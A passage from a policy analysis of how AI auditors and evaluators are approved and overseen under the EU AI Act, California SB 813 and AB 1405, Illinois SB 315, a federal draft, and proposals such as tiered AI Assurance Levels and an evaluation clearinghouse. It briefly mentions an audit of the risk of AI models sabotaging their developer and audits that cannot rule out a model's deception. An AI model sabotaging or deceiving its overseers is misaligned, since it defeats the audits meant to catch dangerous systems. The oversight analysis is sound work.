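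AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the law for that product requires. Software that looks for tumours in scans will usually need a notified body because medical device law requires one. A toy with an AI safety component may not need one if toy law lets the manufacturer rely on standards. The 2026 amendments make clear that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

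The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other uses that providers now assess themselves, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This requirement is sensible after what happened with medical devices, but it could become a reason never to extend the duty, because few companies will train assessors until outside assessment is compulsory.

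### Delays before the first deadline

The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but that November the European Commission acknowledged delays in designating national authorities and assessors, and a lack of standards. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that would designate bodies for AI in medical devices. The Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies, but it is unclear how many the member states have approved so far.

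The EU responded by postponing the obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates, which became law in July 2026.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometrics and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also make it easier to become an AI assessor. A notified body for medical devices can use a single application to cover both devices and AI. Existing product bodies may assess high-risk AI before they have a separate AI designation if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence for this work. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

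Letting experienced bodies start early should prevent the worst of the queues that followed the medical device regulation. But a national authority eager to avoid delays may accept weak evidence of AI expertise from a body that specializes in devices such as heart valves, so checking a body's competence matters more than when it applied.

### Evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini before release. Developers must evaluate the most capable models, which the AI Act classifies as having "systemic risk", and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

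Most of the big developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. Under the code, published in July 2025, signatories commit to having "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need skill and experience in evaluating models, significant expertise in the risk, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they see.

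A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model with respect to the risk. The second is when it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable, since a rule that nobody can follow would only delay releases. But it applies most easily in areas where evaluators are scarcest, which probably include biological weapons. The developer also judges the applicants, so a company that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could reject them all.

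Developers have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they chose an evaluator or how they qualified for an exception. The AI Office can question the explanation, but it doesn't keep a list of approved evaluators and usually learns of the choice after the evaluation is over. The code also commits developers to give some outside evaluators free access after release and to publish the criteria for selecting them. That access could help a new evaluator build a record, even if no developer has invited it to test a model before release.

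### The Commission's own experts

The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, either when the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

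Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They serve two-year terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that Article 68 requires members to have up-to-date expertise and be independent of AI providers. Members also publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

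A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. A third of the members can ask for information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request. These powers give outsiders a way to press the Commission when it is reluctant to confront a company that is investing in Europe. However, the Commission appoints the members and can renew their terms, so the panel isn't fully independent of it.

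At least 80% of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. That leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including the Americans and Britons who do much of the testing of frontier models. The limit matters less for Article 92 evaluations, because the Commission may appoint experts from outside the panel if they meet the same criteria. METR might qualify, but the free credits it gets from developers could cast doubt on its independence.

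The amended AI Act comes closest to the Gujarat reform in its rules for certain high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google turned Gemini into a face-recognition system that needed outside assessment, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment. The Commission would assign the work to a notified body and could withdraw it immediately if the body did it badly. Google would still pay the body directly, but it couldn't reward a lenient one with more of this work.

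| Type of assessor | Who decides that it is qualified | Who picks it for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body, ordinary route | National notifying authority, subject to objections | Provider |
| Notified body working for the AI Office | National notifying authority, subject to objections | Commission |
| External evaluator under the Code of Practice | Developer | Developer |
| Expert in an Article 92 evaluation | Commission | Commission |

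A company selling emotion-recognition software may need an assessor designated by a state, while the developer of a model that could help with a cyberattack decides for itself which evaluators are qualified. This difference seems odd, and it has more to do with assessors' capacity than with risk. Notified bodies have no record of testing frontier models, and requiring their approval now would probably produce slow and superficial evaluations. The Commission can send in its own experts, which partly makes up for this, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people whom the developers want to hire.

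## American laws on who may audit AI

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers judge for themselves which evaluators are qualified to test their general-purpose models. California has begun to have the state make a similar judgement. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate auditors with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to join a public register.

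Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois had introduced that requirement in July with SB 315, the first state law to mandate yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 and the Illinois law take effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Yearly audits begin in Illinois, and California's criteria for expert auditors are due |
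| 1 January 2029 | California's register is due, and unregistered auditors may no longer do compliance audits |

The first Illinois audits will therefore begin a year before California's register has to open. SB 813 also sets no date for the first designation, so a San Francisco developer that needs an Illinois audit in 2028 may find that California has published its criteria but designated nobody.

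### How SB 813 will designate expert auditors

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate AI auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria, and it must have procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

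An applicant must describe its qualifications and show that it meets the agency's criteria. It must also submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use, along with any documents the agency needs to check the applicant's claims. The agency is sensible to ask about methods, but it will need staff who can tell a good hacking test from a poor one.

When the agency writes its criteria, it must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. It must also consider the expertise of the applicant's staff, how the applicant manages conflicts of interest, and the applicant's independence from the companies it assesses. The agency only has to consider these points, so it can decide how strict to be. It could watch applicants test a model, as an accreditation body might, or just read their paperwork.

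An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO may still hope that such a report will win it another contract.

An earlier draft was stricter about money. The version of 24 August 2026 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assesses, according to CalMatters. The version of 26 August, which became law, mentions only operational and management dependence. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could therefore qualify if it persuaded the agency that the money didn't affect its judgement. The change is understandable, since a ban on financial dependence might have left almost nobody eligible. But a limit on the share of income from one developer would have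 been a better compromise.

### Monitoring and removing an IVO

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least twelve months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, describes any relevant changes to its governance or funding, and updates the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

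These reports don't have to include the results of any assessment, so the agency would learn that an IVO had a new funder but not that it had missed a dangerous ability in a model. SB 813 also doesn't provide for inspectors to read an IVO's working papers, as PCAOB inspectors do with audit firms, or for a second team to repeat some of its tests. The agency would probably have to rely on complaints and news reports to discover bad work.

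The procedures for suspension and termination must take six things into account:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably raises doubts about the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

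The fifth item is broad enough to cover an evaluator that is honest but not very good. The sixth, which was missing from the July version of the bill, is useful because evaluators see so much confidential material. The law doesn't settle what happens to an IVO's old reports after it loses its designation. The agency could use a cut-off date, as browser makers do, but customers would benefit from knowing the rule in advance.

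The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may be quick to object to a rule that favours a competitor, but all their companies would benefit from a rule that made audits easier to pass. This risk is limited because the groups only advise, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature.

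### What an IVO's report is worth

Companies do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. Suppose a patient is injured because a diagnostic model missed a tumour. The developer could cite a favourable audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the patient's lawyers could reply that the audit never covered scans from older machines.

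It is unclear which standards will count. An earlier version of the bill told a commission to write them, but the final law has the agency mainly identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for IVOs. The provision also applies to any audit that follows an identified standard, whether or not an IVO performed it, so it gives developers little reason to choose an IVO over another auditor.

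Demand will probably have to come from elsewhere. The White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an external auditor, so a developer that needs one under the accord could cite an IVO's designation as evidence that it chose well. Hospitals and insurers could also insist on a designated auditor.

### From legal protection to relevant evidence

In March 2025 McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill on how long occupational therapists keep patient records, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The state's attorney general would designate these bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

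The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives an example of the problem. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the developer or the company. Certification would also have discouraged companies from looking for faults, because not knowing about them would make it easier to show that any harm was unintentional.

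The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom was thus promoting a law that could have given it considerable power over developers. According to Fathom's *Open Letter*, the group is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. This makes it more independent of developers, but it still had an interest in being designated.

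The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed Fathom's letter in favour of the bill, according to Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). Academics and other experts who wrote to the committee argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while answering to the government.

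Consumer lawyers replied that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so a special defence would mostly help when the standards were bad. The Judiciary Committee also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. The evidence from Gujarat and from supply-chain audits makes this fear reasonable. Fathom predicted a "race to the top", in which developers would seek verification to win customers. That could happen if customers can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, but most won't be able to.

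McNerney gradually removed the legal protection, and then most of the machinery.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the assessors | What the developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against injury and damage claims |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | A certificate, with no special protection in court |
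| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit that courts could consider |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | An audit that courts can consider |

The change in May 2025 was larger than it looks, because a presumption that evidence can overturn protects a developer much less than a complete defence does. A person suing for negligence usually has to show that the developer was careless even without the presumption.

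By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included no legal protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, then objected that the framework lacked clear incentives. This was true, but the main incentive, legal protection, had been removed because other opponents considered it dangerous.

The July version of the bill had a commission of industry, academic, labour and public representatives who would write two levels of standards. The lower level would cover compliance with state law, and IVOs would use the higher level to judge whether a model went well beyond what the law required. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).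 Legislators also heard that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and they dropped it in August.

The final law is cheaper and less open to abuse than the first version. But it gives nobody the job of writing California's standards for testing AI models. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had considered those standards one of the bill's best features. Instead, the state will designate expert independent verification organizations (IVOs) and largely let them choose their own tests.

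Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode supported SB 813 at the end. Anthropic argued that ordinary audits check a company's internal controls, while IVOs would have the expertise to test its models. Anthropic would be one of the companies assessed, so its support is some evidence that the bill requires little of developers. However, Anthropic has also called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models, which would require much more of it.

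The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, was the only opponent listed in the Senate's last analysis of the bill. It thought state designation was premature because AI auditing was still developing, and it preferred national and international accreditation. It also complained that the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs are competent, and that the bill's effect on lawsuits could turn voluntary audits into an expectation. The complaint about competence is the strongest, because the law leaves so much to the agency. The obvious remedy is a more demanding designation process, but the Alliance presumably wouldn't want California to run one.

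### A register of compliance auditors

AB 1405 applies to a different kind of work. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most capable models, to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Anthropic paid a firm to check whether it was following its framework, that would probably be a covered audit, but a METR study measuring a model's hacking skills for a research paper probably wouldn't be.

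From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The auditor must list the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds and the standards it uses. It must also describe the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number to display in its advertising.

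Registration involves no examination or visit, and AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to judge whether the auditor is any good. Auditors must assign teams with the necessary skills, but the agency would usually learn that a team lacked them only after a complaint. The agency's website must state that registration isn't an endorsement, but customers who see an official number in an advertisement may well assume it is, much as people mistook Immensa's enquiries about accreditation for accreditation itself.

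The agency estimated that the register would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. It can charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower estimate, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small research group might not be able to. The state can avoid this problem by paying part of the cost or charging small auditors less.

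Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give the company it audits a signed report that sets out the scope, the results and the evidence behind them. The report must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in its access. METR did this voluntarily in its report on the Hugging Face incident. But the law doesn't require anybody to publish the report or send it to the state, so a customer will see the limitations only if the company chooses to share them.

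### Weaker rules on changing jobs

Earlier versions of AB 1405 had simple rules to stop people from moving quickly between auditors and the companies they audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes 2025 amendments that tightened these rules. The Senate rewrote them on 25 August 2026, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

| Situation | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
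|---|---|---|
| An auditor takes a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned while the person is taking part in the audit |
| Somebody audits a former employer | Banned for 12 months after leaving | Banned for 12 months if the person had a material role in what the audit covers |
| An auditor has a financial interest in the company | Banned, apart from the audit fee | Banned if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
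| An auditor evaluates its own work | No specific rule | Banned |

The biggest loss is the first rule. Under the earlier versions, an engineer who led an audit of a developer's safety controls couldn't have joined that developer for a year. Under the final law, she may not seek or discuss a job there during the audit, but she can start negotiating as soon as it ends. If the developer often hires auditors who were pleasant to work with, she will already know that without discussing a job.

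One argument for the change is that California normally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for whoever they like, so the earlier versions had to make an exception. Another is that a year's ban might have kept good engineers out of auditing. But the KPMG leaks showed how strongly the hope of a job can sway people, and a ban of three or six months for the person who leads an audit would have had few drawbacks.

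The second change seems harmless. A developer's former office manager can now join a team that audits its cybersecurity, while the engineer who ran that cybersecurity has to wait a year. The new ban on auditors evaluating their own work is an improvement. It covers anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company, so a firm that wrote a developer's safety procedures can't later be paid to approve them.

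The August amendments also deleted a rule that barred auditors from disclosing confidential information about an audited company except in certain cases. A developer can still put the same restriction in its contract with an auditor, and AB 1405 does not stop it from demanding a veto over publication.

### Complaints, removal and accountants

Members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. Auditors may not use contracts to stop employees from reporting them, or punish employees who do. This matters because often the only people who know that an audit was careless are the auditor's own staff and perhaps the audited company, which has no reason to complain about a lenient audit.

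The protection doesn't extend to a developer's employees who talk to an auditor, such as Tomek Korbak at OpenAI.

Any violation of AB 1405 is grounds for removal from the register and for referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The agency must first explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. An auditor removed from the register could no longer sell covered audits in California. A small fault could in theory have the same result as a faked report, though the auditor would normally have a chance to correct a small fault first.

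Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. A similar exemption applies to the rules on what audit reports must contain. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

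The exemption avoids putting accountants under two overlapping sets of rules, and they can already lose their licences. But the agency can adopt extra professional standards for AI auditors, and the exemption appears to cover those too. If the agency decided in 2030 to bring back the twelve-month ban on joining an audited company, the ban might apply to a five-person AI auditing firm but not to Deloitte. A board that mostly deals with financial accounts would also have to judge whether an accountant had audited an AI developer properly.

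Supporters of AB 1405 included Anthropic, Fathom, the compliance auditor A-LIGN and several consumer and privacy groups. Oakland Privacy thought the register would help businesses that had never commissioned an AI audit find a qualified auditor. The main technology trade groups opposed the bill. The Business Software Alliance argued that a general system for auditors was premature when the legislature hadn't yet decided which AI problems need audits.

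California has created rules for auditors before creating much demand for audits. According to a legislative analysis from late August, the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Europe's medical device shortage shows the risk of requiring assessments before there are enough approved assessors. Starting with the assessors seems safer, as long as the audits eventually follow.

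### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has started by requiring audits. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law.

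Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from relying on developers' disclosures to having someone verify them.

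The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which examined it while considering its own bill. That phrase is fairly clear when applied to a company's accounts, but much less so in AI, where people still disagree about what a good audit involves.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make the company follow its framework. The report must also explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest. It must name the people who did the audit, which gives them a personal reputation to protect, and disclose any conflicts they have. The lead auditor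 must sign it.

Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency can obtain the full report, while the developer publishes a summary for the public. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If an auditor praised a company's controls in March and the company reported a major failure of those controls in April, officials could compare the two reports as a rough check on the auditor as well as the developer.

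The developer still picks the auditor, and the California committee's summary mentions no licence or register of approved firms, so most of the problems with developer choice remain. An Illinois audit also concentrates on compliance. A developer might write a framework with a very high threshold for concern about biological weapons, follow it perfectly, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

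OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They already use outside evaluators, so the law is probably less of a burden for them than for competitors that don't.

### Licensing auditors in Washington

The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would require audits by licensed auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft for comment in June 2026. It borrows the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) but gives IVOs a much bigger role than California does.

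A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, records and staff. The IVO would check compliance with the act and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and handling of risks were adequate. A developer that followed its own framework could therefore still fail if the framework was weak, which is a clear advantage over the Illinois audit.

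The Center would review the results of every audit. It could refer problems to the federal attorney general or another agency, and would publish periodic reports on the overall findings. It could discipline an IVO that broke the act's requirements, or suspend or revoke its licence.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large frontier developers have audits? | No | Yearly | Twice a year |
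| Who approves the auditor? | State agency | Developer chooses | Federal Center |
| Do officials see the results? | Not routinely | Yes, on request | Yes |

Because the Center would see the results, it could spot a bad IVO much more easily than California's agency could. If one IVO found no problems at six developers while others found several at each, the Center would know to investigate that IVO first. The Center would also evaluate AI models itself, so it could sometimes compare an IVO's conclusions with its own.

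The draft lets developers choose among licensed IVOs, so an IVO could still compete by being lenient, though the Center's reviews might limit this.

The draft would let the federal government decide who may audit frontier developers under federal law. An IVO designated by California would still need a federal licence for this work. Other states are considering their own schemes. TechNet pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5). Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study of licensing. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was seeking more state legislators to introduce bills that would give companies some legal immunity in return for meeting safety standards, so the protection that California rejected may reappear in other states.

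TechNet mainly worries that developers will face several conflicting sets of rules. A twenty-person evaluator has even more reason to worry, because it could spend much of its time applying for approvals. A federal licence would help both developers and evaluators if states accepted it in place of their own or Congress overrode the state schemes, but otherwise it would add another application.

Overriding the states would also have a drawback. If only the federal government could approve IVOs, an administration that disliked strict audits could license lenient IVOs or stop disciplining bad ones, much as the SEC could reshape the PCAOB by replacing its board. As long as states can set their own requirements, a developer that wants to operate in Illinois needs an audit that meets that state's requirements, whoever runs the federal government.

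## Proposals for a body to oversee AI auditors

The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have a federal agency license AI auditors. Other proposals would give the job of approving auditors to a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, or to a federal clearinghouse that would also pick the auditor for each audit. AI auditors could instead form a profession that disciplines its own members, or insurers and large customers could each decide whose reports to accept.

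| | Who would run it | Who would pay | What it could do to a bad auditor | How it would begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style non-profit | A board appointed by several governments | Several kinds of funder | Fine it or revoke its accreditation | Public reports on audit quality, then a law |
| Federal clearinghouse | The US government | Developers that opt in | Stop assigning it audits | Government sets it up and developers join |
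| Profession | Professional associations | Probably members, with some grants | Expel it and publish the reasons | A code of ethics and a list of required skills |
| Market | Each insurer or customer | Buyers of audits and insurance | Ignore its reports | Contracts and policies that ask for an audit |

### A non-profit to audit the auditors

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute, which doesn't approve auditors, as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier developers "effective and universal".

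The same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors". It would write standards for AI auditors, accredit the auditors and inspect their work. For example, it could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether it reached the same conclusion. It could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. Governments would have the final say on its standards, but it could pay more than they do, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

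Several governments would appoint and remove the oversight board's members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This should prevent a single agency from replacing almost the whole board, as happened at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The drawback is that several governments would have to agree before the board could exist.

The proposal is vaguer about funding. It calls for diverse sources, and its first step is for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly. AI companies would then help pay for reports on auditors they had hired, so a compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would be safer.

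Some critics think, with some justification, that it is too early to write standards for auditors. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, notes that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that experts hardly agree on the main risks. A body that set fixed standards now could force auditors to keep using poor tests for years.

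Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting the methods change as AI does. This seems right, although flexible rules make it easier for a developer to shop around for an auditor who interprets them favorably.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The most developed part of the proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much of an audit relies on the developer's word. The cost figures are the proposal's own rough estimates.

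| Level | Length | Rough cost | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | One evaluator or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | An accredited lead auditor, often with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Independent teams, probably with government involvement |

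Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In an AAL-1 audit, a small team would examine one AI system. The team could query several versions of the model with and without safety filters, read some internal documents and interview a few important employees. It would need to be good at testing models, and it would probably notice if this one readily gave dangerous instructions. But it would mostly have to take the developer's word for how it handles its other models.

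An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and read the records of the decision to release the model. It would interview staff in several departments and check that the model it tested was the one customers were using. It could therefore catch a developer that had skipped a test or reported only flattering results, but it could still miss a second model that nobody had mentioned. The work requires experts in biology and computer security as well as AI, so the lead auditor might have to bring in other firms. The auditor would also need income from more than one client and cooling-off periods for staff who change jobs.

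At AAL-3, auditors could examine any model, decision or system, and could account for the developer's use of computing power. The developer would find it hard to train a secret model without leaving a gap in those accounts. The auditors would need people who can study a model's internal workings, and the developer could not pay their fees. The oversight body would receive their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

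At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer is rich, skilled and determined to cheat. Teams that don't rely on one another would make surprise visits, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They would need experts in chips and cryptography, and some might need security clearances. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

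They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

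Recent work doesn't fit the scale neatly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was unusually deep, but short and narrow enough to seem closer to AAL-1. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, though OpenAI limits what Apollo's staff can see. AAL-2 also requires an accredited auditor, so strictly speaking nobody can do an AAL-2 audit until someone sets up accreditation.

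The scale would be useful even without an oversight body. A hospital that saw "AAL-1" on a report would know that the auditor hadn't ruled out deception. The scale also grades auditors' access and effort more than their choice of tests, so it should stay useful longer than a list of approved benchmarks. The risk is that a developer will advertise its model as "independently audited" and leave out the level. Brundage and colleagues would require the audit report to state the level, and want its conclusions to lapse when the model changes significantly.

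### Who would get accredited

Under the Brundage plan, individual auditors would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or testing model capabilities. A firm's accreditation would depend on its staff's qualifications and its quality controls. Anyone relying on an audit of biological weapons risks could then check that the audit team included someone qualified in biosecurity.

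Accreditation could shut out academics and volunteers, who find many of the faults in AI models but may lack the time or money for exams. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do limited work on an audit, such as technical analysis, and would offer extra training to university researchers. They also want "safe harbours", which would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and losing their accounts.

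These measures would help a professor who joins an accredited firm's audit more than a student who investigates a model alone, because the protection would apply only to people who follow established practices, and somebody has to decide what those practices are. A developer might also start refusing access to anyone without accreditation. An approving body could prevent some of this by making clear that accreditation is for audits that others rely on, and that nobody needs it to publish research.

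The people best placed to write the accreditation rules also stand to gain from them. Brundage and colleagues want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish the accreditation programme. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, though not all of them necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Any of these organisations could benefit from a rule that matched its existing practices.

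Commercial auditors also want rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the compliance auditor A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is true, but an established firm that wanted fewer competitors would make the same argument, as with Desai's call for minimum qualifications.

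Small research groups and large assurance firms would probably favour different rules, so each could object if the other went too far. However, they might agree on rules that kept newcomers out. The best protection is a board on which neither group has a majority, but Brundage and colleagues ask only for "significant" outside representation.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

An accredited auditor can still be lenient if the developer hires and pays it. Many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to address this by no longer letting developers choose their auditors.

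The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from developers that opt in. It would use the fees to support accredited auditors, including new ones, and would assign an auditor to each audit. Suppose Google joined and wanted an audit of a new model's hacking skills. The clearinghouse would choose an auditor without a conflict of interest, and the auditor couldn't win more of Google's business by writing a lenient report.

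The clearinghouse proposal combines two parts of the Gujarat reform, a common pool of money and the assignment of auditors by an outside party, but it would probably need back-checks too. The plan to fund new auditors is sensible, since assignment works only if there are enough auditors.

The proposal's main weakness is that developers can stay out. A company that prefers to choose its own auditor has no obvious reason to join, and the companies that most need a strict auditor are probably the least keen. The scheme could also collapse as members leave. If running the clearinghouse cost $6 million a year and six developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million. If three left, the others would each pay $2 million, which would give them a reason to leave too.

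A separate memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes the same problem in a voluntary federal scheme. Executive Order 14409 created classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers can't see the tests or check that the National Security Agency applies them consistently, so they may decide that taking part isn't worth the time. The clearinghouse could avoid this secrecy by publishing its standards, but it would still have to give developers a reason to take part.

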